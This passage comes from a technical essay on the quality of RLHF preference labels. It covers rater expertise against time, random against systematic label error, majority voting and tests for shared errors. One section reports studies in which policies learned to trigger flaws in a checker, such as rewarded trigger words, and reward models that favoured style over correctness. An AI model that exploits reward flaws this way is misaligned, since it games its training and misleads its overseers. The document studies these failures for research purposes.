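Google's reply is reasonable if the form has a separate question for each quality. A rater who knows no chemistry can then say whether an answer about a reaction is well organised and leave the question about correctness blank. If the form asks only which answer is better, her opinion of the layout is recorded as a judgement of the whole answer, including the chemistry. Her note can prevent this only if someone reads it and either sends the prompt to a chemist or drops the label before it is used to train a reward model.

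If raters can skip without limit, those paid per item may skip whatever looks slow, and if everyone skips the hardest prompts, those prompts get no labels. A buyer can allow skipping and have the supplier pass skipped prompts to a specialist. The share of prompts skipped in each subject shows where the workforce lacks knowledge.

### What careful grading by specialists costs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for specialists judging work in their own field and taking their time. It tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering drawings. Graders from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and gave detailed reasons for their choices.

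Graders took over an hour on average to make a comparison. The first time a grader judged a given task, it took 109 minutes, which the researchers price at $86 using median wages, though they note that these wages probably underestimate what such experienced people cost. Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task from scratch, so judging it for the first time took about a quarter as long as doing it.

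Two graders agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If one piece of work is always better, the graders never call a tie, and their errors are independent, 71% agreement means that each grader picks the better work about 82% of the time. If the graders tend to make the same errors, they pick the better work less often than that.

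Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since graders also considered structure, style and appearance. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's, so agreement may be lower for current models than for those of 2025.

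Even experts with an hour and the right background can still prefer an answer for reasons other than correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the study and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly.

### When to buy minutes and when to buy knowledge

To catch an error, a rater has to examine the part of the answer that contains it and recognise that it is wrong. If these two steps are independent,

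catch rate = share of the answer examined × share of errors recognised when examined

Giving raters more time raises the first factor, which is how much of the answer they check. Expertise mainly raises the second, though a specialist who needs less time per check also covers more of the answer.

Suppose a rater examines 30% of an answer and recognises 80% of the errors in that part, so she catches 24% of all errors. Unlimited time could raise her catch rate to 80%, but perfect knowledge with the same coverage would raise it only to 30%. If she instead examines 80% of the answer and recognises 30% of the errors there, more time can raise the rate only to 30%, while perfect knowledge would raise it to 80%, so the buyer should pay for knowledge.

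Specialists' higher pay complicates this. The next table uses the same 500-word answer, with 20 claims, one of them false. A generalist earns $20 an hour and needs two minutes per check. A specialist earns $50 an hour, close to the $47 implied by the GDPval figures, and needs one minute because she already knows much of the subject. She recognises 90% of the false claims she examines. The generalist recognises 80% of the false claims that anyone could settle by looking them up, and 30% of those that take specialist knowledge. All these rates are invented.

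| Rater and time | Price | Claims examined | Catch rate, if anyone can look it up | Catch rate, if it takes specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, 15 minutes | $5 | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| Generalist, 37.5 minutes | $12.50 | 85% | 68% | 26% |
| Specialist, 15 minutes | $12.50 | 65% | 59% | 59% |

For $12.50, the slower generalist catches more of the errors that anyone can look up, but the specialist catches more than twice as many of the other errors. The specialist is better value if the generalist recognises less than 69% of the false claims she examines. Above that rate, paying for more of the generalist's time is better value.

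Whether a rater needs to be a specialist can vary by subject within one batch of labels. Dates, prices and quotations are usually easy to look up, so generalists with enough time can check them. Drug doses for unusual patients or the validity of a contract clause may require a specialist from the start. A buyer can also split the work on a single answer, with a generalist checking the sources and a specialist judging only the claims that the sources don't settle.

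### A pilot that shows which is missing

The buyer can find out whether raters lack expertise or time by testing four groups: generalists and specialists, each with the current time budget and with three times as much. All four groups judge the same answers, which contain errors in the proportions the policy normally produces, and the buyer compares the share of errors each group catches. The table gives four invented outcomes.

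| Generalists, 15 minutes | Generalists, 45 minutes | Specialists, 15 minutes | Specialists, 45 minutes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 65% | Minutes |
| 20% | 25% | 60% | 65% | Knowledge |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 65% | Both |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% | Something else, such as a tool or clearer instructions |

Each group also needs correct answers to judge, so that the buyer can compare false alarm rates. With 100 wrong answers per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A sample of this size is large enough to tell the rows apart but too small to detect a small gain. If each group judges 100 wrong and 100 correct answers once, the raters cost $14,000 at the wages above. Specialists with 45 minutes account for $7,500 of this. A buyer who could never afford them for ordinary work can leave them out, but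 then can't tell the last two rows apart.

A follow-up question costs much less than another group. After a rater submits her verdict on a wrong answer, the buyer points to the sentence with the error and asks whether it is correct, giving her time to look it up. If she now says it is wrong, she had the knowledge but did not examine the sentence closely enough. If she still thinks it is correct, she lacks the knowledge. If she says she noticed the error but thought it too minor to matter, as the surgeon did with the advice on washing hair, the buyer needs to change the instructions. The buyer should also ask about some correct sentences, or raters will soon learn that every sentence they are asked about is wrong.

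## Random noise and systematic error: what each does to a reward model

Even specialists with plenty of time get some labels wrong, and developers train the reward model on those labels too. Random noise is error that favours no particular kind of answer and is independent between raters, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Systematic error favours the same kind of answer across raters and items, as when most raters prefer the tidy /safedir function to the secure one. In the simplest theory, enough labels average out the random noise, but adding labels does not remove the systematic error from the reward model's scores.

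### Random flips

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, but real raters record a share ε of their choices the wrong way round. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or preferred B and slipped. The observed probability is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half gives

observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

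Random flips pull the preference towards 50%, but not past it unless the flip rate ε exceeds 0.5. If 80% of careful raters would choose A, 68% of labels favour A when raters flip 20% of them, and 56% when they flip 40%.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a buyer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is ahead. The table shows this for p = 80%, along with the score gap the Bradley–Terry formula would fit.

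| Share of labels flipped | Labels that favour A | Score gap | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times |

If no labels are flipped, about 11 labels on this pair are enough for A's lead to exceed the 95% margin of error. If 40% are flipped at random, it takes about 267, so random noise is harmless only if the buyer can afford the extra labels.

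Flips also limit the gap between two answers' scores. If raters flip 20% of labels, at most 80% of the labels for a pair can favour either answer, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.39 points, even between a perfect answer and a useless one. The answers stay in the same order, but the scores understate how much better the best ones are.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss for each label with

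corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the reward model gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning. The usual loss is 0.11 if the label is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), the corrected losses are −0.63 and 3.03. The corrected loss then averages 0.11, which equals the usual loss when every label is right.

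The researchers tested this by training GPT-2 large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the standard of correctness and randomly flipped 40% of the 10,000 labels. By the formula above, the full set then carries about as much information as 400 clean labels. The policy's average score fell from 0.99 with clean labels to 0.78 with the noisy ones, and the corrected loss raised it to 0.94.

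The correction assumes that the flips are random. Suppose only 44% of labels favour the correct answer on some class of pairs, because most raters find the wrong answer more convincing. A developer who assumes 20% random flips would estimate that, without them, the share would be (0.44 − 0.2)/0.6, or 40%, making the error larger. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning an unknown flip rate on held-out labels, but held-out labels from the same raters have the same bias.

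### When most raters are wrong

A careful rater can still be right only 44% of the time. If she correctly labels 20% of a class of pairs by checking them, and relies on an impression that is right for 30% of the rest, the partial-checking formula gives her accuracy as 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

Buyers often ask several raters to judge each pair and keep the majority verdict. The next table compares such a class with one on which raters are right 60% of the time, assuming that raters make errors independently.

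| Raters per pair | Majority is right, if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if each rater is right 44% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% |
| 5 | 68% | 39% |
| 25 | 85% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 11% |

With five raters, the 39% chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances that exactly three (26.7%), four (10.5%) or all five (1.6%) are right. Each additional pair of raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, because raters are usually wrong on this class.

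Keeping only unanimous verdicts lowers label accuracy on these pairs. All five raters are right on 1.6% of them and all five are wrong on 5.5%, so only 23% of the unanimous labels are correct. The same filter improves the labels on the class where raters are right 60% of the time, where 88% of unanimous labels are correct.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem, as can an average q. If raters are right 90% of the time on four fifths of pairs and 44% of the time on the rest, they are right 81% of the time overall. Taking a majority vote of five raters makes the labels on the second group less accurate, but overall accuracy still rises to 87% because the majority is right on 99% of the first group.

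### A lean in the Bradley–Terry scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, a shared lean towards plausible answers adds a fixed amount b to the score of the more plausible one. If answer A is better and answer B looks better, then

log odds of choosing B = (r_B − r_A) + b

The reward model cannot separate b, the bias toward B, from the rest of B's score. If b is 0.12, B outscores A whenever A's real lead is less than 0.12 points, so the bias reverses only close comparisons. If b is 1, B outscores any answer that careful raters would have preferred to B up to 73% of the time.

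In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest a possible source of systematic error: distressing work may lead raters to favour answers that immediately validate a user's feelings. Suppose affected raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating answer. Across all labels, the preference for that answer rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If the two answers were otherwise equal, it rises from 50% to 53%, which adds log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 to the gap between their reward scores.

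These values are illustrative. The researchers present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they say nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real RLHF data. The same arithmetic applies to a bias towards confident or long answers.

As with the /safedir functions, extra labels only make the estimate more precise. The result is 53% with either 1,000 or 100,000 independent labels, but the margin of error falls from three points to 0.3. The larger dataset leaves less doubt that raters prefer the validating answer, and a developer could easily take that as confirmation that the answer is better.

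Correlation between raters is a separate problem. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with shared training and conditions, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The average shift is still three points, but the margin of error grows to about 14 points, so the buyer is less likely to notice the shift.

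Training the policy can turn a small score gap into a large change in behaviour. In the ideal case the researchers analyse, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

Correcting for random noise can increase the damage from a lean. Randomly flipping 25% of labels roughly halves the score gap between closely matched answers, and a developer can offset this by halving the penalty, λ. But if the scores still contain a lean of 0.12, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the lean multiply the odds by 11 instead of 3.3.

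### More noise where checking is harder

The derivation for random label flips assumes the same error rate for every pair, but raters make more mistakes on answers that are hard to check. This difference can bias the reward model even if no rater favours plausible answers.

Suppose some pairs differ only in layout and others only in correctness. Careful raters would care much more about correctness. Ordinary raters see layout differences at once and flip only 5% of those labels, but they flip 40% of the correctness labels because they can seldom finish checking the answers.

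| | Pairs that differ in layout | Pairs that differ in correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful raters choose the better answer | 70% | 95% |
| Score gap from careful labels | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Share of labels flipped | 5% | 40% |
| Actual labels that favour the better answer | 68% | 59% |
| Score gap from actual labels | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Now the reward model scores a correct but untidy answer against a neat but wrong one. If it adds the two gaps, a model trained on careful labels would put the correct answer 2.1 points ahead. A model trained on the actual labels would put the neat answer 0.39 points ahead, which corresponds to a 60% preference for it.

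Every flip in this example is random, and more raters would identify the better answer in each kind of pair. But collecting more labels on both kinds would only make the 68% and 59% estimates more precise. Correcting for the average flip rate doesn't help enough either. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average is 22.5%, and the correction leaves gaps of 1.57 for layout and 0.68 for correctness. The developer has to estimate a separate flip rate for each kind of pair, or give raters enough time or help to reduce the larger flip rate.

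Other models of human choice have the same difficulty. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied people's choices between short sequences of moves in a grid-based game. A model based on how far each sequence fell short of the best possible play predicted these choices better than the usual model, which adds up the rewards in each sequence. But the better model assumes that people recognise optimal play, and the researchers note that this is less true where people have less expertise.

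Error rates for automatic checkers also vary greatly with difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that one checker with no reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Human raters may not show the same pattern as strongly, but a buyer should not assume that one flip rate covers both easy and hard pairs, or that it will stay the same as the policy improves.

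### Experiments with random and shifted labels

An experiment on real preference data broadly supports the theory of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 8,700 answer pairs that raters had scored on a seven-point scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale and tested the models on two standard sets of answer pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

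| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing a label with a random one does less damage than flipping it, because three of the seven possible labels still favor the right response and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels shrinks the average lead as much as flipping a quarter of them. Replacing 75% leaves a quarter of the lead, so the set carries about as much information as 540 clean labels. The model trained on that set still did far better than chance.

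Random noise reduced the reward model's accuracy more where the better answer was harder to identify. With 75% of labels replaced, accuracy fell from 94% to 87% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and from 73% to 55% on its hard chat pairs.

The same researchers also tested what they call systematic shift noise, in which they moved each selected label one point up or down the scale with equal probability. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, ranging from 80.8% to 84.6%. Such a move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse any preference, and on average it favours neither answer. The result is reassuring for buyers whose raters disagree about the difference between "better" and "much better", but it doesn't show that reward models tolerate systematic error, because the test didn't cover raters who prefer the wrong answer.

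### Accurate on the test set, wrong elsewhere

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that even a little noise can do more harm than the flip formula implies. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons of robot movements. A program labeled the comparisons using a known reward function, so they could measure both the reward model's accuracy on new pairs and how well the robot then did the task.

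Even without noise, a reward model's accuracy on test pairs often did not match the performance of a robot trained on its scores. In a task where a robot feeds a patient, the reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to give higher scores as the spoon moved in that direction, even after it had passed the mouth and gone behind the head.

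The researchers then simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One flipped 10% of labels at random. Another made random errors mainly when two movements were almost equally good, and mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. Noise made the robots perform much worse, even though accuracy on test pairs stayed high. Adding more of the noisy labels appeared to make performance even worse.

The flip derivation only covers pairs like those in the training data. Several reward functions can rank those pairs almost equally well but disagree about other pairs, and noise can change which one training produces. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, with zero meaning equivalent. On the movements in the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165).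 On the movements the robot made after training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

The differences are small, the results average only three runs, and the reward models were tiny networks that read joint angles and distances. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to language models, but the underlying problem could. If the labels only cover answers with up to six citations, for example, they don't determine how the reward model will score an answer with 30. A buyer who tests the reward model only on held-out pairs from the same set won't see how it scores such an answer.

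### Errors that a policy can exploit

Researchers have studied the effect of wrong rewards most thoroughly for automatic checkers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this work that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

For random errors, they cite a theoretical analysis that uses the difference

J = catch rate − false alarm rate

If J is positive, the policy learns in the right direction but more slowly. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In comparisons of programs, the share of right labels was 1/2 + J/2, so a class of pairs that raters label correctly 44% of the time has a J of −0.12.

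Policies can often tolerate a lot of random error. In one study in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a test of 500 maths problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

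An error that the policy can trigger at will does much more damage. In another study, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained without the flaw. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because correct answers earned more reward.

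Some systematic errors do only limited damage because the policy can't turn them into a general strategy. When researchers used a model's own mistakes as the reference answers for 10% of problems, its average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points, compared with 9.8 points when they did so for every problem.

Raters can make either kind of error. If they don't know that an insurance premium for part of a leap year should use 366 days, their labels will reward the wrong rule, but only in answers about such premiums. A bias towards an assertive tone or extra citations affects answers on every subject, and a policy can easily produce more of both. An intermittent bias may also be easier to exploit in preference training than in the checker experiments. A checker gives the same reward for a trigger as for a correct answer, so a trigger that seldom works isn't worth using. A reward model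 adds its bonus for tone to the rest of the answer's reward, so even a bonus of 0.12 increases the total if an assertive tone doesn't reduce the rest.

The evidence for this distinction comes mostly from mathematical tasks and from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy. The review covers reward models trained on human preferences only where they help explain the errors of automatic checkers. It does cite one preference-learning study in which errors tied to features of the items considerably harmed a method designed to withstand noise.

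### Learning the answer or predicting the rater

A capable model may have knowledge that its raters lack, so training on their flawed labels need not limit it to their level. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests this by training large models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones. The method worked better on language tasks than for reward models.

The researchers warn that their experiments may be too optimistic about human labels. Their large models had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A model can predict from the text that a hurried rater will like a confident answer, but it can't predict a random slip that way. They leave open how different kinds of bias in the labels affect what the stronger model learns.

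*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mainly theoretical study, concludes that the weaker model's accuracy and the training objective are the main limits on how well the stronger model generalizes. It also concludes that excessive training leads the stronger model to overfit the weaker model's labels.

A model trained on flawed labels may still be a good starting point for learning from correct ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to a large model's internal activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy across several language tasks. Accuracy rose to 78% when they first trained the large model on the weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. This suggests that a buyer could train on ordinary labels and then add a set of reference verdicts, but it doesn't show how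 few verdicts would be enough, or whether the method works when the labels are biased towards plausible answers.

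## Telling systematic error from random noise in a set of labels

Extra labels average out only random noise, so a buyer should find out which kind of error a set contains before paying for more. Four tests can help. Three compare the labels with reference verdicts or with specialists' judgements, and the fourth examines a reward model trained on the labels.

### Count the pairs that every rater gets wrong

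For this test, five or more raters independently judge the same pairs of answers. The buyer, who needs a reference verdict on each pair, then counts the pairs that every rater got wrong.

If five raters are each wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of pairs. The share can be somewhat higher just because some pairs are harder than others. If raters guess on 60% of pairs and are always right on the rest, each is still wrong on 30%, but all five are wrong on 1.9%. Even if they guessed on every pair, all five would be wrong on only 3.1%.

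If the result is 8%, raters must be doing worse than guessing on some pairs, because a shared cause pushes them towards the wrong answer. They would produce this result if they were wrong 90% of the time on about one pair in seven.

The table gives invented labels from five raters on ten pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
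| Rater B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rater E | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Each rater is wrong on three pairs, and all five are wrong on pairs 3 and 7. If their errors were independent, fewer than one table in 3,000 would contain two pairs that all five got wrong. But raters who guessed on every pair would produce two or more such pairs in about 4% of tables, so ten pairs are too few for a reliable test. If all five raters were wrong on 8% of 200 pairs, that would be 16 pairs, compared with about six if everyone guessed.

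A wrong reference verdict can produce the same pattern, because five raters who are right will all appear to be wrong. The buyer should have someone re-examine every pair on which all the raters disagreed with the reference, which takes little work if there are only 16. She should also show the two answers in random order, so that a shared habit of picking the first one doesn't look like a preference for plausible answers.

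*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports this test on nine AI models, which judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have given fewer than one. Guessing on the hard items doesn't explain this either. If the models had guessed among the three labels on half the items and been right on the rest, all nine would have been wrong on about 13. In about half of the shared errors, the models labeled a pair as a contradiction when it wasn't one.

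The reference verdicts in this study came from a majority vote of 100 people. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide as much information as four to six independent ones, while the nine models provide as much as about two. But the human figure can't reflect an error that most people make, because the majority vote makes that error the reference verdict. A buyer who uses her raters' own majority as the reference will miss their shared errors for the same reason.

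### See whether more raters improve the majority verdict

In a second test on the same labels, the buyer calculates how often the majority is right with one rater, then three, then five. In the table above, a single rater is right on 70% of pairs, and the majority of any three is right on 80%. The majority of all five is still right on only 80%, because the raters share their errors on pairs 3 and 7.

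The next table shows what to expect in larger sets of labels. Each rater is wrong 30% of the time overall in every column. In the last column, raters are wrong 90% of the time on 13.5% of pairs and 21% of the time on the rest.

| | Independent errors, equally hard pairs | Guessing on 60% of pairs | Shared error on 13.5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters wrong | 0.24% | 1.9% | 8% |
| Majority right, 5 raters | 84% | 70% | 81% |
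| Majority right, 9 raters | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Majority right, 25 raters | 98% | 70% | 86% |

With five raters, the majority is right almost as often when errors are shared as when they are independent. The difference is three percentage points, which a sample of 200 pairs can't reliably detect. The difference is much larger with 25 raters, so the buyer may need to pay for that many on part of the sample.

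Majority accuracy also stops improving when raters are guessing. The buyer can tell guessing from shared error by counting the pairs that every rater got wrong. Raters who are guessing need more time or knowledge, but if they share an error, the buyer needs to find out what is misleading them, which may be a convincing style or a badly worded instruction.

In Kohli's experiment, the majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation where the models' errors were independent and some items were harder than others, the majority vote was right on about 94%.

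Statisticians often express shared error as an effective number of raters:

effective raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent raters.

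This figure summarises how much the raters' errors overlap, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. They found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of AI judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. Accurate judges can also share errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

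### Have specialists relabel a sample

Nearly all ordinary raters make certain errors, and a buyer may have no reference verdicts to find them with. In that case, she can have specialists rejudge a random sample of the labelled pairs, with plenty of time and without seeing the original labels. If the original errors were random, they should not favour any kind of answer.

The buyer has to decide beforehand which features to examine, such as length, confident tone or number of citations. If she tests 20 features that are unrelated to the labels at the usual 5% level, on average one will appear to matter by chance. The table gives invented results for length in 300 pairs.

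| Specialists' verdict | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is right (160 pairs) | 144 | 16 | 10% |
| Shorter answer is right (140 pairs) | 56 | 84 | 40% |

The specialists changed 72 labels, and 56 of the changes favoured the shorter answer. Raters were wrong four times as often when the shorter answer was right as when the longer one was. The two error rates differ by 30 percentage points, well above the margin of error of about nine points.

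The buyer should compare these error rates rather than the number of changes in each direction, because the changes can mostly favour one side even when raters have no bias. If the longer answer were right in 240 of the 300 pairs and raters made random errors on 20% of them, specialists would change 48 labels in favour of the longer answer and only 12 in favour of the shorter.

A difference in error rates doesn't prove that raters prefer long answers, because long answers take more time to check and raters may miss more errors in them. Giving raters more time would do more to reduce missed errors than to correct a preference for length. The specialists may also share the raters' bias, in which case they will leave the affected labels unchanged and the bias will go undetected.

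### Test the reward model where looks and correctness conflict

The last test requires a set of pairs with known right answers and a reward model trained on the labels. The buyer measures the model's accuracy on pairs where the right answer looks better and, separately, its accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer looks better. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between the two, as it can for raters.

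Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, *RM-Bench*. They started with detailed, formatted answers, some right and some wrong, and had GPT-4o make two plainer versions of each, one without formatting and one cut to the essentials. They then paired every version of a right answer with every version of the wrong one. On the "Hard" pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of the time chose the right answer only 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

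In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the right answer, which explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. A wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66.

Researchers still use the Hard pairs, for example in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026). *BiasReducer* also describes 1,000 pairs in which people preferred one answer although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs test whether a reward model can predict an unusual preference, but the people who chose the shorter answers may have been wrong, so the pairs don't test whether the model prefers correct answers.

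A large gap between the two groups of pairs shows that the reward model favours style, but rater error may not be the cause. Longer answers in the training data may really have been better more often. Random noise can also increase a reward model's reliance on length. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after reversing some labels at random. The correlation between answer length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. A buyer who finds a gap should have raters judge the same pairs. If they choose the right answer equally often in both groups, the reward model's preference for style probably has another source.

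### Why agreement is not enough

Without the ticks and crosses in the ten-pair table, a buyer would see only which answer each rater chose. All the raters agree on five pairs. They are right about pairs 2, 6 and 9 and wrong about pairs 3 and 7, but the votes look the same in both cases. She could not identify the wrong unanimous verdicts using any statistic calculated from these votes alone.

Shared errors raise Cohen's kappa here too, as they did for the raters who missed the same wrong answers. If the answer shown first is right in half of these ten pairs, kappa is 0.6, compared with 0.16 if the raters made the same number of errors independently.

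When raters agree, people can also mistake each vote for independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of systems using the votes of ten AI judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted each item once did not.

The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, is a more elaborate way to infer the right answers from votes. In outline, it works as follows:

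1. Take the majority verdict on each item as the provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often she agrees with these answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to the raters with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

A method that uses agreement between raters can identify a careless rater without any reference verdicts. But as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the method assumes that raters' answers are independent given the right answer. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this use of agreement as "a popularity contest for labels".

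In the ten-pair table, each rater agrees with the majority on nine pairs. The simplest version of the method would therefore estimate each rater's accuracy at 90%, although it is 70%. If five independent raters with 90% accuracy agree, the odds that they are right are 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. The method would give these odds for all five unanimous pairs, two of which are labeled incorrectly.

Suppose a specialist now joins and gets all ten pairs right. She disagrees with the majority on pairs 3 and 7, which the majority got wrong. The method therefore estimates her accuracy at 80%, the lowest of the six, and gives her vote the least weight.

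A method that assumes raters err independently can fail even when it is given each rater's real accuracy. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three raters in which such a method gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. They also prove that it can keep making errors on a fixed share of items as the number of raters grows, even if every rater does better than chance.

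Plain majority voting is sometimes the safer choice. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two kinds of item and a group of workers who are experts on only one of them. In that case, majority voting's error rate falls much faster than Dawid–Skene's. In Kohli's main experiment, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items and majority voting on 72.0%, though Dawid–Skene did slightly better on another set of items.

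Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared errors and choose a voting method. When they used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a method for each of eight sets of factual claims, the result was plain majority voting every time. A buyer may therefore gain more from using trusted examples to find shared errors than from a more sophisticated voting method.

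### How stable preference labels are

Three recent studies examined whether people's preferences and ratings are stable. None compared the labels with reference verdicts, so none measured correctness directly.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and had each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, Wu showed participants their chosen answer on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. For four pairs per person, Wu secretly showed the other answer instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

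The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labeling. The page showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to notice. In 35% of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. In 21%, they gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer. The study is mainly evidence about noise, since it suggests that many preferences are weak enough to go either way. It also shows that a plausible written reason is poor evidence that a rater had a good reason when she chose.

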